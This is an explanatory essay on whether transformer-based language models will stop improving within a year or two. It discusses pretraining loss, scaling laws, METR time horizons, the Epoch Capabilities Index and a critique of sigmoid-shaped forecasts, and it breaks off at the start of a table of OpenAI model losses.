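# Will AI based on transformers and large language models stop improving within a year or two?

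## What a plateau would be and where progress comes from

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. Almost all such models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The models have improved quickly since then. Some people who follow the field expect the improvement to level off within a year or two, while others expect it to continue at its present pace or speed up.

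### From tokens to agents

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks that software cuts from a text and replaces with numbers. A typical vocabulary has 100,000 or 200,000 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through dozens of layers. Each layer begins with a step called attention, which compares the vector at each position with those at earlier positions and adds a mix of their content, weighted by relevance. In "the river burst its banks", attention adds information from "river" to the vector for "banks", shifting it towards the sense of land and away from money. The layer then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To write text, software picks a token using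 these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer sequence.

A model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how pretraining first sets these weights. They start out random, and the model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. A loss function scores the predictions, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how to adjust each weight to make the true text more likely. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the fourth. A probability of 0.5 yields 0.69, and 0.05 yields 3.0. The average over all tokens is the loss,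 also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

A model at this stage is called a base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the intelligence comes from the base model and that most other techniques only harness it. Those techniques are still needed because a base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions.

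Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. The checker can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run tests on a program. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written by Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful and honest assistant among the things models learn at this stage. Since 2024 developers have also used RL heavily to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

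Inference is the use of a finished model, whose weights no longer change. Each additional token requires another pass through the network, so a model that reasons for 50,000 tokens uses far more computation than one that replies in 50. On hard problems, the extra computation often produces a better answer. Generating many attempts and keeping the best one often does too.

An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its environment. The model alone only emits tokens. It becomes an agent through a scaffold (Raschka's word is harness), the software that supplies instructions, tools and memory. To repair a faulty program, for example, the model writes a command to open a file, and the scaffold executes the command and returns the contents as new tokens. The model then writes an edit, and the scaffold runs the tests and returns the error message. The loop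 continues until the tests pass or the budget runs out. In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it.

### Four things called a plateau

The term "AI plateau" can mean that training inputs have stopped growing, that loss has stopped falling, that measured ability has stopped rising, or that AI's effects on the world have stopped growing. Any of these can happen without the others.

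Inputs can stop growing for reasons that have little to do with technical limits. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel compares language models with supersonic airliners. Engineers knew how to build the planes, but they were too expensive and noisy to be worth halving the time of an Atlantic crossing. Raffel cites Epoch AI's analysis that the cost of training language models grows roughly fivefold each year, and this growth could stop for similar reasons. Models might still improve, since better methods get more out of the same hardware. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. That is far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Anthropic's inputs may still have grown, but raw computation contributed less to the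 gains than people thought.

Models can improve without a lower pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical pretraining losses, between 0.902 and 0.904. Yet Faisal reports that they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss than any of the three, about 0.876, but scored 137, below the older o1.

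Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much progress would continue if loss stopped falling. With the base model's loss held constant, ability still rose by 6.9 ECI points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best such models. Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over neatly to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a cap on loss pushed those companies to put everything into post-training. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that models would keep improving, but more slowly, if pretraining stalled.

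Measured ability can stay almost flat while the work behind it continues. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it scored 126.2 on the research organisation Epoch AI's index of model ability. Eleven months later, the best score was 126.5. Anthropic's best model had improved much more in that time, though, rising from 119.5 in July 2023 to 126.5 in February 2024.

AI's effects on the world don't simply track its test scores, because usefulness depends on other things too. *Are LLMs not getting better?* looks at data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on whether AI-written code would be merged (accepted into a software project). Under this strict standard, the length of task at which models succeed half the time drops from 50 minutes to 8. The essay finds no sign of improvement in merge rates since early 2025, even though the top ECI score kept rising over that period.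 Code review is only one early step between ability and economic effect, and a stall in merge rates may reflect what reviewers want more than what models can do. Effects can also continue after ability stops improving. If no model improved from tomorrow, hospitals and law firms would still spend years working out how to use the ones they have.

### What would count by the end of 2028

Of the four, the dispute is about measured ability. Inputs and loss matter because they affect it, and effects follow from it with a lag. Strictly, a plateau is a period of at least a year in which the capability of the best models stays flat or rises at a small fraction of its recent rate. The window runs from December 2026 to the end of December 2028, so a plateau would have to begin by the end of 2027 to last a full year within it.

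Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If "a small fraction" means a quarter (others might choose a fifth or a third), then a plateau is a twelve-month stretch in which the best score rises by no more than about 3.5 points. A fall to 6 points a year, the pace of models without reasoning training, would be a slowdown, meaning that progress continues at a clearly lower rate. That would still be serious for anyone who has bet on 14. Shorter lulls are very weak evidence of a plateau. The best score rose by only 0.3 points between August and October 2025, then by almost 3 in the next six weeks.

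However, a test based on one index is fragile. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the best model in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a year's gain of 3.5 points would fall within the measurement error. Other measures would also have to show a plateau, and they may not. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures with the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, built from coding tasks that allow five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have put the most effort into training. A convincing plateau would have to appear in those fields too, since a stall only on tasks that are hard to check would leave the main source of progress intact.

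Benchmark saturation can look like a plateau on a chart. When the best models score 97 out of 100 on an exam, their successors can gain at most 3 points, however much better they are, so the line flattens. Checking whether progress has actually slowed requires tests on which the best models still score well below the maximum.

A deliberate pause is harder to distinguish from a plateau. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November 2026, and Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. If several companies held back for a year, publicly visible progress would stop even though the technology had not reached a limit. The difference would show once the pause ended. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*,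 point out that under a cap on loss, researchers would keep finding better algorithms without using them in larger models, and that a company released from the cap could catch up very quickly, perhaps to near the original trend. Nobody would expect that if the field had run out of ideas. Evidence from inside the companies would also help, because their best internal systems can be ahead of anything on sale.

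After GPT-4, the record rose only 1.4 points in almost thirteen months, reaching 127.6 by April 2024. Today's threshold would class that as a plateau, although the interval for GPT-4 was nine points wide, so the true change could have been much larger, or negative. Five months later, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6. A plateau therefore describes only the period measured, and someone who had correctly identified one in spring 2024 and expected it to continue would have been badly wrong by autumn.

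### Levelling off and falling short

Arguments that language models will never reach human-level ability are often used as evidence that they will soon stop improving, which is a different claim. EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025), an essay for university administrators, suggests that language models may be nearing their limits, partly because they lack grounding in the physical and social world, struggle with complex reasoning, and may not lead to human-level intelligence without breakthroughs in other branches of AI. A model could have all these faults and still be much better next year than this year. The essay also argues that the electricity and money behind ever larger models cannot keep growing, which does bear on timing. It appeared shortly after GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025; by the following June the record was 162.5. That rise counts against an early levelling off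 but doesn't show whether language models can reach human-level ability.

Whether AI progress plateaus is a separate question from whether AI reaches human level. A model could gain 14 points a year through 2028 and still be unable to learn a new job over several months as an ordinary employee does, in which case there would be neither a plateau nor human-level AI. If scores stalled throughout 2027 and a new training method revived them in 2029, the plateau would have been real, but the prediction about human-level ability would remain open. Progress could also level off beyond human performance. Pachocki gives a reason not to measure AI against humans at all, which is that an AI only has to surpass enough human abilities to be very useful or very dangerous, and it can do that while remaining poor at others.

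### The inputs to progress

Developers improve pretraining by adding compute (computation, in practice chips running for months), adding or improving data, and finding algorithms that get more out of both. Researchers often combine compute and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. If a company triples its physical training compute and finds a method that reaches the same result with half the operations, its effective compute grows sixfold. After pretraining, developers make further gains through reinforcement learning (RL), longer reasoning at inference time, and better scaffolds. It is hard to tell how much each has contributed, partly because, as Epoch AI notes, heavier RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

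The leading laboratories disagree about whether compute or algorithms contribute more to progress. Pachocki sees growing compute as the driver and new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way, since algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. In Faisal's account of Anthropic's disclosures, algorithmic progress has outpaced the growth of raw compute. If finding better algorithms requires ever more compute for experiments, a freeze on spending would slow both algorithmic progress and the growth of compute. But if algorithms can advance on a steady budget, progress could continue for some years after the investment boom ends.

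Different inputs have also driven progress at different times. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. Progress from pretraining then picked up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

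Each input can run short for a different reason. The supply of human-written text is finite, compute requires money and electricity, reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, and better algorithms depend on new ideas. One input has already made up for a shortfall in another for years at a time, so a shortage of just one would probably cause a slowdown at most. A plateau would require several shortages at once, or a single shortage, such as a collapse in funding, that spread to the other inputs.

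## How capability is measured and whether the curve is bending

Most claims that AI progress is speeding up or levelling off rest on two measures. METR's time horizon measures the length of task a model can complete, and the ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Both were still climbing in November 2026. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the strongest statistical case for a plateau. It argued in February that the horizon data already showed a curve past its steepest point.

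### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its announcement of the paper (2025), METR explained that it chose to measure task length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

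METR starts from a set of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes version 1.1 of the set as 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. An easy task may only require looking up a fact. One of the harder tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up a Python tool for testing trades by writing custom code for graphics chips, which takes programmers about eight hours.

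METR then times software engineers, typically about four per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it relies on an expert's estimate.

Next, each model attempts the tasks, usually several times each, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. If p is the probability of success and t is the human time,

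log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how much its chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. That chance is 50% when the right-hand side equals zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). METR found that GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points imply a β of about 0.56 and roughly a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task, so a model can still complete some tasks longer than its 50% horizon. The horizon refers to the length of the task, and METR ignores how long the model spends working. Because the curve has only two parameters, its ends cannot move independently, and METR (2026) warns that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

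Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that horizons grow exponentially, and its slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new horizons mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, according to METR (2026), but the recent trend was steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about that update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that the pace will drop back in 2026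 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute.

The pace of improvement had not dropped back by November 2026. METR's original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May, and METR published a new version, with a longer set of tasks, on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of 3.6 months, again about tenfold a year. On the new chart, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

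### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A time horizon needs tasks with known human times, and most benchmarks have none. Epoch AI gets round this with item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. Every model has an unknown ability and every benchmark an unknown difficulty, and the expected score depends on the gap between them:

expected score = σ(s · (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

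The number s measures how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Software estimates all these quantities together from every available score. Two models can be compared without taking the same test, as long as a chain of shared tests connects them, so Epoch can add a harder benchmark when an old one stops being informative. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Nguyen and Fithian note the drawback that an ECI score has no meaning outside the index, while a time horizon is measured in hours.

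The record among Epoch AI's scores has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. If progress were slowing, the rate should have fallen during that period, but it has not. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

The newest scores are higher than that line predicts. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, above GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169, and a week later Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. A gain of 11.5 points in the five months since Fable 5 is nearly twice the usual rate. Five months is a short period and each score is uncertain by several points, so the acceleration may not last, but the gain is hard to reconcile with a slowdown that began in 2025 or mid-2026.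 METR also found that progress on Anthropic's own version of the index had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

### The case that the curve has already turned

Ge and colleagues took METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

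horizon = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂)

A sigmoid starts out looking like an exponential. It is steepest at its inflection point and then flattens towards a ceiling, here γ. METR had considered this shape in an appendix to its original paper but set it aside because its fit put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated that the inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

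They also offer an explanation. On their account, base models improved exponentially until scaling became too expensive, and reasoning training, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, then kept the total growing. They write this as

horizon = γ₁ · base(date) · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning(date))

where base and reasoning are both sigmoids, and the reasoning term is zero for models that do not reason. The two parts multiply because reasoning training achieves little on a weak base model and a lot on a strong one. The fitted inflections are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

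A theorem backs up the explanation. Suppose that k technologies each follow a sigmoid, that their inflection points are evenly spaced a distance a apart (with a at least 2), and that overall capability is their product:

f(x) = σ(x − a) · σ(x − 2a) · … · σ(x − ka)

Ge and colleagues prove that f grows like e^(kx) before the first inflection, continues to grow steeply until the last one, and then stays between 1/4 and 1, so that no more than a fourfold gain remains. This is because the proportional growth rate of f at any moment is roughly the number of technologies that have not yet reached their inflection points. While several are still early in their growth, f looks exponential. Each technology that matures lowers the growth rate, and growth ends once all have matured.

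The theorem is correct, but it doesn't determine the value of k. If a new technology arrives whenever an old one matures, the product can keep growing exponentially for as long as that continues. Ge and colleagues accept this and say that the forecast depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, a question they leave to people who know the field. The theorem also implies that doubling times should lengthen as technologies mature, but METR's estimates have fallen from seven months to under four. A new technology that improves faster than its predecessors could explain the change, but that would be a reason to expect fast growth for a while.

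Ge and colleagues reported that the simple sigmoid fitted METR's horizons most closely. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 204 for the product of base and reasoning sigmoids, 340 for METR's exponential, 512 for a flexible spline version of the two-part model, and 2,875 for an exponential version of it. If the horizons are in minutes, as they are in METR's data, the simple sigmoid typically missed by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. But Ge and colleagues had fitted the simple sigmoid to minimise this same error, while METR minimised error in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, that their models have more parameters, and that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to.

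### What later models did

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. On 6 June 2025 the longest published horizon was o3's 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4 reached 1 hour 50 minutes a month later. A curve with a typical error of five minutes must pass close to those values, so its ceiling is between 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

The first model to exceed that ceiling, Claude Opus 4.5, came out five days after the last model in the fit. Its horizon was 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's episode 47 (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so Opus 4.5 alone could not refute the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, four days before the date on the paper, and could refute it because its whole interval was above the ceiling. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities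 (again)*, gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Multiple of a ceiling of 3 h 40 min | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 0.4 | tdo |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | 0.5 | tdo |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 0.6 | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 50 min | 1.3 | AXRP |
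| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 3.3 | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 40 h (a working week) | 11 | Faisal |

METR changed its tasks over this period, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. No plausible adjustment closes an elevenfold gap, though.

The two-part model allows more growth, but still too little. Its reasoning curve is halfway up in June 2026 and its base curve is past halfway, so from that date each can at most double, and their product can at most quadruple. Until then the model follows METR's old trend. Starting from about 1 hour 40 minutes in June 2025 and doubling every seven months, that trend reaches roughly six hours by July 2026, which puts the final ceiling below 24 hours. This estimate is rough because it uses the published inflection dates rather than the full set of fitted values, but GPT-6 Astra is well above that ceiling.

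### Why the fit misled

Much of the trouble comes from fitting the time horizon itself instead of its logarithm. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds. A curve that put it at four minutes would be wrong by a factor of 120, yet the squared error would be about the same as for a curve that missed GPT-5's 137 minutes by four. The early models therefore hardly affect the fit, and the curve's shape depends on the eight models released from September 2024 onwards. Fitting the logarithm makes an error of a factor of two count equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5, so the curve has to fit six years of growth.

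Fitting the trend to time horizons in minutes has some merit. Someone who wants to know how much work a model can take over cares more about an hour's error on GPT-5 than about any error on GPT-2, and measured in minutes, progress from late 2024 to late 2025 did look more linear than exponential. But the uncertainty in a horizon is proportional to its size. METR could not say whether Opus 4.5's horizon was two hours or twenty. A fit in minutes gives the most weight to the longest horizons, which are the most uncertain in absolute terms.

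The early part of a sigmoid is almost exactly an exponential. Suppose a sigmoid initially doubles every seven months, and compare it with an exponential that keeps doubling at that rate. Four doublings before the inflection, more than two years ahead of it, the sigmoid is only 6% lower. Two doublings before, it is 20% lower, and at the inflection it is half as high. Horizon estimates for single models are uncertain by far more than 20%, and by more than a factor of two near the top of the range, so measurement error hides the difference until after the inflection. The ceiling is just as hard to estimate, because doubling it and moving the inflection seven months later hardly changes the early part of the curve.

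*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same point with a Bayesian model. Its author fitted four shapes for the growth of ability to METR's results: a straight line (exponential growth in horizons), a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The straight line reached one-month tasks in September 2028 on average and the quadratic in November 2027, while the saturating curve almost never reached them. A METR researcher replied that the alternatives would probably fit less well with data back to 2019. When the author added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

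So a good fit to past horizons is weak evidence for any particular future, and that applies to METR's line as well. Ge and colleagues say they aim only to expose how fragile such forecasts are, and they succeeded. They call their method an alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal, and describe continued exponential growth as plausible. Later models have exceeded the ceilings that Ge and colleagues fitted, but this doesn't rule out every sigmoid, because someone could always fit a new one with a later inflection and a higher ceiling.

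### How far to trust the horizons

The test above depends on METR's numbers, which several people have checked. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the relationship, using a flexible curve shared by all the AIs, and tested it on task families they had held back. Their version predicted more accurately than the standard one on all twelve of their measures.

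The relationship was close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AIs. A modest improvement could therefore take a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger improvement, though both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. This makes progress in the period after GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, look faster than it was. It cannot explain the speed of progress in 2025 and 2026, when the best models already had horizons longer than 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth itself, since release dates are not used to estimate the horizons.

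Their analysis also describes how a false plateau could appear. The tasks they studied stop at about 30 hours, and the relationship between task length and difficulty for an AI may not stay regular beyond that. If difficulty rises steeply somewhere between a week and a month, horizons would stall there even while ability improved at its usual rate. If difficulty barely rises over some range, horizons would surge even though ability was improving no faster than before.

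*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human task completion times that METR treats as exact. These times come from a few attempts or from guesses, and they leave out people who failed. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, and at recent rates a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. Errors that grow with task length are more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and true growth has been faster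 than the chart shows.

Other critics question whether the tasks resemble real work. METR's own *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls them "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, and says that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. An essay in *Transformer* criticising the chart adds that AI companies train heavily for tests of this kind, so several benchmarks may agree only because they share the same errors.

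Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would again shift the line without changing its slope. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. If that continues, progress on real work could slow while benchmark horizons keep doubling, but four months of data from one company are not enough to establish this.

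### When the test runs out

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, is a recent case of benchmark saturation. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" Tier 4 scores will be flat from now on because they have almost no room left to rise.

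Under the formula behind the ECI, a benchmark score can flatten even as capability keeps rising. A climb from 5% to 97.6% is a gain of about 6.6 units on the ECI's scale, and another gain of the same size would take the score from 97.6% to 99.997%. The first gain raises the score by more than 92 points. The second raises it by 2.4, which a couple of flawed problems could easily hide. The slope of a benchmark is therefore most informative in the middle of its range, and benchmarks launched in the same year will tend to flatten together.

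When a model solves most of the longest tasks, its estimated time horizon becomes imprecise instead of levelling off, because the task length at which it would succeed half the time is near or beyond the longest in the data. This had happened by March 2026. Cotra counted 19 tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Results also began to depend on the analyst's choices. METR (2026) found a mistake in the model it uses to estimate horizons, and correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

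Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive to build and slow to time, and few engineers will spend weeks on a test. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that a time horizon still makes sense for tasks that long. A bug that takes an hour to fix is a single problem, but a month of software work usually splits into pieces that several people can do in parallel, so an AI that handles 80-hour tasks reliably might manage much larger projects by dividing them up. Forecasts have been unstable for the same reason. In January 2026 Cotra expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and in March more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week falls between the two forecasts.

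In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that measuring ability is becoming more difficult. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which depend on judgment and cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The best scores on these tests are far below the maximum, so the tests will not saturate soon. But they need expert judges, and without earlier results for comparison, they cannot yet show how fast models are improving.

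## Pretraining: scaling laws and the record of loss

Pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a base model predicts text, avoids some of these problems. It needs no expert judges, and no model predicts ordinary text perfectly, so there is usually room to improve. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 explains in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Pachocki favours it partly because it saturates less easily than benchmarks and because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. If pretraining were approaching a limit, the loss should show it first.

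### The scaling law

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of weights (also called parameters), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are fitted constants.

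The term A/N^a is the loss due to the model's finite size. A small network cannot represent every pattern in its training text, and this term shrinks as the network grows. B/D^b is the loss due to finite training text. A model trained on only two examples of a rare word or theorem will predict it badly. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because people's writing is not fully predictable. Nothing in the first chapter of a novel determines the name of a character introduced in the second, so even a perfect predictor has to spread its probability over many names.

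Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times the compute allows a model about 3.2 times as large to train on about 3.2 times as much text.

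| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.072 and the second by 0.051. A third would lower it by 0.036. Returns diminish, but there is no wall, meaning a point beyond which extra compute stops helping. Each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the loss remaining above E. At a wall, a run with ten times the compute would lower loss by less than the formula predicts, leaving it above the curve.

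The compute needed for each further reduction in loss grows quickly. If effective compute rises by the same factor every year, the loss above E shrinks by a constant percentage, so the yearly fall gradually gets smaller. According to the formula, loss will stop falling only when the inputs stop growing.

The constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data from a published chart and found that the formula fitted it poorly. Their corrected fit keeps the formula's general shape, but E is 1.82 and the data term shrinks faster, so the losses in the example become 1.97, 1.92 and 1.89. Chinchilla was 0.25 above the floor on the original constants and only 0.16 above it on the corrected ones, so the estimate of how much room was left is more than a third smaller, though both fits used nearly the same data.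 Nobody has measured E directly. It is extrapolated from models well above it, and it differs from one kind of text to another, so any claim that language models are close to the limit of prediction depends on that extrapolation.

### From loss to ability

Even a fall of 0.05 can matter, because small differences compound over a long piece of work. The probability that a model writes one particular text of n tokens is e^(−nL), where L is its average loss on that text. If L falls by 0.01, a particular 1,000-token program becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. The chance of solving a problem doesn't rise nearly as much, because many different programs may solve it and the weaker model may already have found one. Still, a model that is slightly less likely to make a mistake at each step can be much more likely to complete a long task.

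Average loss also doesn't show which tokens a model has become better at predicting. Most tokens are easy, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a long word, and good models already predict them almost perfectly. The remaining loss comes mostly from a minority of hard tokens. A fall of 0.02 could come from better predictions of tokens that depend on reasoning, such as those in the next line of a proof, or of facts that hardly matter, such as the date in a file header.

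OpenAI's researchers lean towards the optimistic reading. According to *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, an article by Weights & Biases, which sells tools for training AI, small improvements in loss can produce disproportionately large changes in behaviour, because a model that compresses text better has found more of the text's underlying structure. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though this is a guess rather than an observation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

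The scaling law predicts loss well, but not what a model with that loss will be able to do. GPT-4.5, for example, scored low for a model with its loss.

### OpenAI's record

For several years outsiders could only guess at the losses of the leading models. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of its internal code, which it had held out of training. Code is more predictable than prose, so these losses are far lower than those in the Chinchilla example and cannot be compared with them. The table lists the losses that 机器之心 and overfeed.news report for OpenAI models, alongside the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

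| OpenAI model | Released | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
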